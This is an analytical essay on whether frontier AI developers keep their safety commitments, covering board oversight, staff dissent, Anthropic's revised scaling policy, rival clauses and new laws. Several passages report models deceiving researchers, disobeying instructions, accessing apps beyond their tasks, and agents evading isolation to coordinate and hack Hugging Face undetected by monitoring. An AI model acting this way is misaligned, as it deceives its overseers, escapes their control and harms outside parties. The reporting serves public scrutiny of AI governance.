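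The participants still disagree about what Altman did. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman several times gave them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Altman has called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

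The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited these findings when he rejected Toner's account. The two accounts are partly compatible, since directors can lose trust in what a chief executive tells them about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

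The dispute is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a board blocked a release, because it was not about one. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation, and a board that could point to alarming test results might keep more of them on its side. Delaying a model is also a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, which may be why Kolter's committee has met no resistance. But the events of 2023 showed that a board's legal power has little effect if the staff and a rich partner can rebuild the company elsewhere. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in 2024 that companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

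### OpenAI cancels a model

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a major release, apparently without any such fight. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards.

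The cancellation is good evidence that testing before release can stop a release even when a company is in a hurry. OpenAI had already launched three models that month. But holding the model back was easier than it might have been, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and customers were unlikely to welcome a model that used their apps without permission. The delay was also short. By November OpenAI had released a successor, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

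Under OpenAI's rules, the final decision belonged to Altman or someone he designated, unless the board stepped in. The case therefore shows that test results can persuade OpenAI's leaders, but not that anyone could have stopped them if they had wanted to go ahead.

Six weeks earlier the company had also slowed its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for success) on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It took both steps after its models had broken into Hugging Face and the attack had become public. It restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold.

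OpenAI's leaders had little written guidance at that point, which made it much harder to hold them to account. In its 2025 framework, the company had expected to revise its rules before any model reached Critical, the highest level of danger. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in hacking. *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI had not yet published the revision, and argues that the company was improvising its safeguards.

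### Staff as enforcers

If the leaders decided to ignore their own framework, employees would probably know first. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected violation and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Under Anthropic's more detailed procedure, staff can report anonymously and have more than one person to report to, and the board receives an update every quarter. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive.

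Employees can enforce a rule only if they can see when it is broken. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. The change is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it also means fewer people could notice a misleading report.

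Leaders can also penalise people for speaking out. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

Some employees have resigned instead. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, public attention to AI risk then surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown that month,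 but it is hard to name any practice at Anthropic that changed because Coxon left.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few days before, which gives that reply some support. The cancellation doesn't answer the complaint about culture, because a company can cancel one release and still press constantly for approval of the others.

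Resigning can also harm safety. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, which deprives it of its strongest critics. On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio nevertheless urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. Whether leaving would help depends on how easily the companies can replace them and whether they had any influence while they stayed. Robinson's case complicates both positions, because Robinson was the person best placed to write an honest safety report but had concluded that staying was not worthwhile.

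A large group is harder to replace than one researcher. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and in November Amodei proposed legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The similar titles suggest the letter had some influence, although these leaders may have reached the same view independently. The letter was addressed to the government, so it put little direct pressure on any chief executive to keep an existing promise.

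The 2023 staff letter that saved Altman's job worked within two days because its signatories threatened to leave and had somewhere to go. Their demand was also in their financial interest. Employees who threatened to leave over a dangerous release, by contrast, would be trying to delay a product that might raise the value of their shares. They might still do it, but the 2023 letter does not prove that they would.

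Employees' latest warnings are about unreleased models. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Neither company made a commitment in its response. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

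### Breaches that nobody outside can see

Outsiders could see that Grok 4 was released without a system card. If a company uses a new model only for its own research, outsiders may not know that the model exists, and no customers are waiting for a report on it. Internal use can still be dangerous, because the model may have access to the company's computers, its security systems and the training of its successors. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

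The companies' own rules are also looser for internal use, which makes it less clear what would count as a breach:

- Google DeepMind assesses a new model's critical abilities before its first release outside the company. If a model could help people to misuse it, the company has to reduce that risk for external users but not for internal ones. For models that could speed up AI research, its rules also cover "high-risk" internal uses.
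- OpenAI applies the framework it wrote for regulators to models it has released, and to internal ones only in some cases. The older *Preparedness Framework* does require safeguards during development, but only for models at the Critical level.
- Anthropic promises a public analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow assessment also delays the report.

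The attack on Hugging Face shows that outsiders may not learn of a failure inside a company for weeks. From 12 May 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged messages on an improvised board. A team noticed this that month but missed its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, staff patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI realised that its models were behind the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it and gone to the police. It told the public on 21 July, ten weeks after the first messages.

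Nobody has shown that OpenAI's leaders knowingly broke a rule in those weeks, and they may not have known enough to do so. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on the runs it thought riskiest. If the company itself took that long to understand what its models were doing, a rival or a journalist had almost no chance of doing so. Outsiders found out because the agents attacked another company, which had its own reasons to speak up, whereas a shortened test or an ignored objection leaves no outside victim to report it.

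Outsiders can struggle to establish whether a safety team still exists. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the month before. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). It can be just as hard for outsiders to tell when a company has shown restraint. The public learned about the two delays that Kolter's committee had requested because Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit.

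One remedy is to give outsiders access before anything goes wrong. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot in which assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for them to talk to employees, settle disputes with the company and publish what they find. An assessor who can question staff might hear about a skipped test that never appears in a system card. But OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed on the scope of their work, so the arrangement still depends on its leaders' consent.

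## Did established developers loosen their promises because of rivals?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety policies that let them do less if other developers are careless. Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are the easiest to trace, because the company has published every version since September 2023. Its board approves each change, so each version shows what Anthropic was willing to promise at the time.

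### One clause, from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models needed safeguards that weren't ready. It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state or other clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only if AI was useful in stopping that actor, and only in consultation with governments.

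In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, so that the other developer no longer had to be anything like a rogue state. Anthropic could now lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections, and this seriously endangered the world. Its reasoning was that its own models would then add little to the existing danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. It dropped its earlier promise to consult governments first.

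The main promise remained in both versions. Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only after putting the stronger safeguards in place and reassessing the model.

Anthropic gave up that general promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic planned, for example, to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and publish a risk report every three to six months. Its recommendations for the industry were much stricter, and it wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

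The difference between what Anthropic recommends for every developer and what it plans to do itself is largest for AI that can do most of the work of AI research. Anthropic thinks any developer with such a model should be able to make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage consists of ambitious security research, complete logs of critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better internal red-teaming. Those measures are substantial, but Anthropic could carry out all of them and still fall short of the standard it recommends.

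Readers then asked whether the company could still pause. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could do so whenever it thought fit. Its legal right to pause had never been in doubt, and that right gives critics no commitment to hold the company to.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists three scenarios in Appendix A. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

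| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
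| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

These commitments reverse the older clause. In 2024, a rival's carelessness could release Anthropic from a promise, so the promise held if nobody knew how careful rivals were. Now a promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals, and without that evidence it need not delay.

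One competitor breaking the norm is also enough to void both of Anthropic's promises to delay. Suppose two competitors are about to build highly capable models, and only one has strong safeguards. The first scenario doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because it requires every such competitor to have strong safeguards. Only the third could apply, and it doesn't require a delay.

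More competitors make the second scenario less likely. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence of its own safety, the chance that all of them do is 51% with three competitors and 33% with five. The 80% is invented, and the real figure may be much lower for some companies, which publish very little about their safeguards.

In the repeated game, if a company abandons a practice whenever anyone breaches it, a single newcomer can end the practice. The second scenario has the same weakness. It does reward openness, because a company that can prove its models are safe may oblige Anthropic to match it, and Anthropic hopes such commitments will help prevent an inadvertent "race to the bottom". But if two companies adopt the same clause and each waits for the other's proof, neither has to do anything.

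### Which scenario applies now?

The threshold that these scenarios rely on stopped being hypothetical in November 2026. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate. In the second case, the speedup must also plausibly have much to do with the automation of research, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Twice the normal rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grew threefold in a year, the combined gain would be 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold in a doubled one.

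On 9 November, the company wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended filing for its share listing, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

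Outsiders had thought the threshold might be closer than Anthropic had admitted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed that the models at that date posed a low catastrophic risk. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

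Anthropic did not say in the filing that any of the three scenarios applied, and it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. On a plain reading, neither promise to delay seems to bind it. Even if it expects a highly capable model soon, the first scenario also requires clear evidence that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and everyone else are well behind. The second requires strong evidence that competitors close behind have catastrophic risk under control. Such evidence is hard to imagine, because in late November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release.

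Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that it was putting off training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions). No specific incident prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, will not begin before January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. CNN's Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced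 models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called these steps "voluntary and unilateral", so he did not present them as required by the policy. Anthropic had also kept Mythos from general release for four months, which Amodei cited in October when defending the company's record (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Since February, then, Anthropic has held back more even though it has promised less about pausing. That counts in its favour, but its leaders chose each delay and can end it when they like.

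### Rival clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added a clause similar to Anthropic's 2024 clause to its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had no such clause. If another developer releases a model with a "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

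The last two conditions give outsiders something to check. They also set a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but only at the level of the rival's protections. If the rival has none, almost any safeguard meets that minimum, and any further limit depends on the judgment about overall risk.

Google DeepMind's condition was broader and vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that they would protect society only if all the relevant developers provided something similar, and said that its own decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did. It didn't say how many others would have to adopt them, or how it would decide. Anthropic's distinction a year later between company plans and industry recommendations rests on much the same reasoning.

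Meta defined its most serious risk category partly by comparison with other available models. Under its February 2025 framework, it would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome if it could not reduce the risk sufficiently. A model doesn't uniquely enable an outcome if another available model gives the same help, so another company's careless release could move a Meta model out of this category without Meta having to invoke an exception or announce anything. Meta also promised not to release models in a second category, those that bring a catastrophe significantly closer, but it did not promise to stop developing them. Google DeepMind and Meta have both published newer frameworks since.

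By early 2025, three of Anthropic's main competitors had made some allowance for each other's behaviour. Anthropic's actions in 2026 were unusual mainly because it had previously promised more.

### For and against the change

Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all showed restraint but no one benefits from doing it alone. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, so the world could end up less safe if one paused while others continued without strong protections. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its influence over policy and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

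The argument is strongest for harms that a single careless developer can cause. It also assumes that rivals would carry on regardless and that the company that paused would fall far enough behind to lose its influence. A leading company can test the first assumption by slowing down briefly and watching what the others do. Anthropic's six-week delay may turn out to be such a test, but it began too recently to have a result.

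The argument is weaker for accidents inside Anthropic. If Anthropic lost control of one of its models, the danger would come from Anthropic, whatever OpenAI was doing. A pause would remove that danger while it lasted. Anthropic's leaders could still reply that a less careful company would soon have a similar accident, but they would then have to show that Anthropic is more careful.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund credited Anthropic with being honest about what one company can promise and with committing to more public reporting. But they said that withdrawing a well-known promise reduces trust and gives other companies an excuse to do the same.

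This honesty has some value, because a promise that a company intends to abandon under pressure can mislead governments into thinking they needn't act. Anthropic must also say in its new risk reports when it considers its models dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Under the old policy, it might have been tempted to decide that a model had not quite reached a threshold, because admitting that it had would have been so burdensome.

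But the expense was partly intentional. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the first goal was to create "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on safeguards. If a company may not train its next model until a safeguard is ready, its executives want the safeguard finished. Anthropic has replaced that pressure with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. By early April it had reached two of them, the launch of its security research projects and an internal report on data retention. Reaching them in less than six weeks could mean that the roadmap works, or that those goals were easy.

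The loss of trust is easier to see. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive", and recalled that Anthropic employees had never told them the company was bound only if every other company adopted a similar policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The old promise was never strictly unconditional, because the 2024 clause allowed an exception. Anthropic overlooked that clause when it wrote in February that its previous policy had applied "without regard to" what other developers did. But nobody had used the exception, and it was a much smaller loophole than the new policy's lack of any general promise.

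Amodei's own theory suggests that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to loosen their promises. In this theory, which he calls the "race to the top", Anthropic adopts a good practice, recruits and customers reward it, and competitors copy it. When candidates accept a job because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. If competitors watch Anthropic this closely when it adds a practice, they will also notice when it withdraws one. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had rival clauses before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so they did not get the idea from it.

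### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest attempt to judge whether promises have weakened. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute found that developers had weakened their pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

The institute is not neutral. In March 2023 it published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so it was likely to give pause pledges a lot of weight. In November 2026 it condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). But anyone can check the finding about pledges by comparing Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 versions.

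Because the index relies on public evidence, its reviewers can see when a company openly withdraws a promise, but not when it keeps the promise on paper and ignores it in private. The index captured the weaker promises but missed the restraint that followed, because OpenAI's pause in training, its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay all came after 3 June.

### Did a rival's breach cause the change?

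Anthropic's leaders blamed competition for the company's decision to ease its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

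A competitor can move ahead quickly without breaking any norm, and Anthropic didn't name a company whose breach had forced the rewrite. After describing how developers with weak protections might set the pace, it wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", and it repeated that sentence in July. Anthropic was therefore anticipating norm-breakers rather than responding to one.

This fits Fudenberg and Koh's mathematical model of a race better than it fits the simple claim that conventions fail when someone breaks them. In the model, firms may refuse to stop merely because they suspect that a rival never will, so a convention can fail before anyone breaks it. But a suspicion is much harder to check than a breach, and a company that wants more freedom can always say that it expects the worst of its competitors. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic would have had to argue that a particular developer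 was endangering the world, which it no longer has to do.

There were other reasons for the timing. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model crossed it, the policy required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims. Anthropic was therefore close to the point where its promises would become burdensome, regardless of how its rivals behaved.

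System cards provide a second test, because Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without one both came before Grok 4. Even before those releases, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that investigates a question across many websites, on 2 February 2025 but did not publish its system card until 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available that month without a card. When the Gemini 2.5 Pro card appeared, outside experts criticised it for containing little information. OpenAI published its new framework, including the clause on rivals, the day after it released GPT-4.1.

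Both companies were in a hurry, but neither seems to have been reacting to xAI. A week before the launch of deep research, Altman had welcomed DeepSeek as a new competitor and said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. In April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine models, when they had once had months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. Rivals probably did contribute to these lapses by producing good models quickly. Safety declines in the same way in Armstrong's race, where no team breaks a rule.

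Both companies also excused the late and missing cards by narrowing the rule while claiming to respect it. Chafetz and Pozen call this decomposition when politicians do it.

### Loosening without a norm-breaker

An organisation can also lower its standards without pressure from a careless rival. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers first found such damage in 1981. They studied it and concluded that the joint had enough margin to be safe, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made further damage look more normal. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters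 advised against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures, but had gradually changed what counted as acceptable through decisions that each looked reasonable.

Barkett and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI, with Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX as their precedents. The 737 MAX had software that could automatically push the plane's nose down. Boeing first designed the software for rare manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The extended version relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

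In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and listed where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Others had not been designed to show that a model would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale, as the policy required. Anthropic judged that these shortcomings had created minimal risk at most. Its new policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the sixfold requirement.

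Anthropic gave sensible reasons for both changes. It said the short deadline had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and that nobody knew how to measure the margin precisely. Neither reason involved a competitor. Both may be right, but the changes still follow the sequence Vaughan described, in which a company misses its standard, nothing bad happens, and the company changes the standard.

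In May 2025, Anthropic made a smaller change, narrowing its standard for protecting model weights to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for states. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at that level came from users bypassing the safeguards. Similarly, xAI exceeded its limit on dishonesty within days and removed the limit the following year.

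The comparison with Challenger has limits. The engineers Vaughan studied did not see themselves as lowering a standard, and few outsiders knew about the damaged O-rings. Anthropic publishes its changes with explanations, and critics objected to the largest of them immediately. Some changes also tightened its commitments. In April 2026, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to approve outside reviewers.

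Challenger and the 737 MAX are also famous only because they ended in disaster, and engineers relax many standards that were too strict. A damaged O-ring was physical evidence that the joint was not working as designed. A three-day delay in testing is much weaker evidence of danger, and AI developers have no agreed measure of how much safety margin is enough.

Normalization and competition can both be causes. Boeing chose to update the old 737 instead of designing a new plane after Airbus, without breaking any convention, began winning large orders for a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a reason to play down the new software.

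## Can law and outside checks replace restraint?

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer decides what its framework promises. After California made these frameworks compulsory, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, and xAI removed its numerical limits for releasing a model. Neither change was obviously unlawful. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, while the European Union has given its regulators more power to judge the precautions themselves.

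### What each law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states in its findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. A California State Senate press release said the bill turned voluntary commitments into law to "establish a level playing field". In Chafetz and Pozen's terms, this is displacement by law. xAI's missing system card may have strengthened the case for the bill, but it didn't start the process. In September 2024, ten months before Grok 4, the governor had convened the working group that informed the bill.

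SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of deployment, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators (a system card can serve as this report);
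- regularly send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve an AI model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out certain crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escapes control.

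Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this wording. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the usual deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that an office within New York's financial regulator will be able to write further rules, whereas California's legislature has to update its definitions itself.

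Illinois went further with SB 315, which passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, large developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It puts the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must test their models (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers, The Next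 Web reported that month.

| Law | Start | Who has the main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
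| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard, because developers will sell the same models across the country. The laws cover some practices much better than others:

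| Practice | American state laws | EU AI Act | What stays voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Carry out the tests promised in the company's own framework | Evaluate models, including by simulated attacks | In the US, the choice of tests and the time allowed for them |
| System card | Publish a report by deployment | Keep technical documentation for regulators | Detail beyond the required contents |
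| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and explain changes | Assess and reduce systemic risks | In the US, how much risk to accept |
| Staged access | No general duty | No general duty, though the Commission can restrict a model | Whether to hold a model back, and for how long |
| Information sharing | Report serious incidents to the state | Report serious incidents to the Commission | Warnings to other developers |

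Staged access is the practice that depends most on rivals' restraint and the one these laws do least to require. Incident reports also help other developers less than they might, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymized annual summary.

### Whose standard?

Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks is much weaker than requiring them to meet an outside standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

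Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing any model that fails a certain test, and its new model fails. Releasing the model anyway would break the law, but the company could probably release it lawfully if it first removed the test from its framework. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but nobody in the state government would have to accept the justification.

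The law may therefore discourage precise promises, because it is easiest to tell when a company has broken them. xAI dropped its numerical limits six months after SB 53 took effect. It has not said that the law was the reason, but legal caution could explain the change.

SB 53 still makes quiet decomposition harder. A company has to announce material changes to its framework and give reasons for them, so critics can object. The law's rules against misleading statements and its duty to report incidents apply whatever the framework says.

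The EU comes closer to an outside standard because the Commission can decide that a company has not reduced a risk enough. But companies that follow the EU's code of practice still set much of the standard themselves, since they define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, though regulators can question their choices.

### The voluntary federal arrangements

No federal law requires American developers to test a model or submit it to the government before release. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump cancelled it on the first day of his second term, according to CGTN (2026). A binding rule made by executive order can therefore end as suddenly as a convention.

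Trump's order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary programme. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House in early August and agreed to a framework that lets the government review frontier models. The government did not publish the framework, and smaller developers objected. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. The secrecy may protect information about dangerous abilities, but rivals and journalists can't tell when a company has broken the terms. The programme therefore does little to support a convention that depends on breaches being visible.

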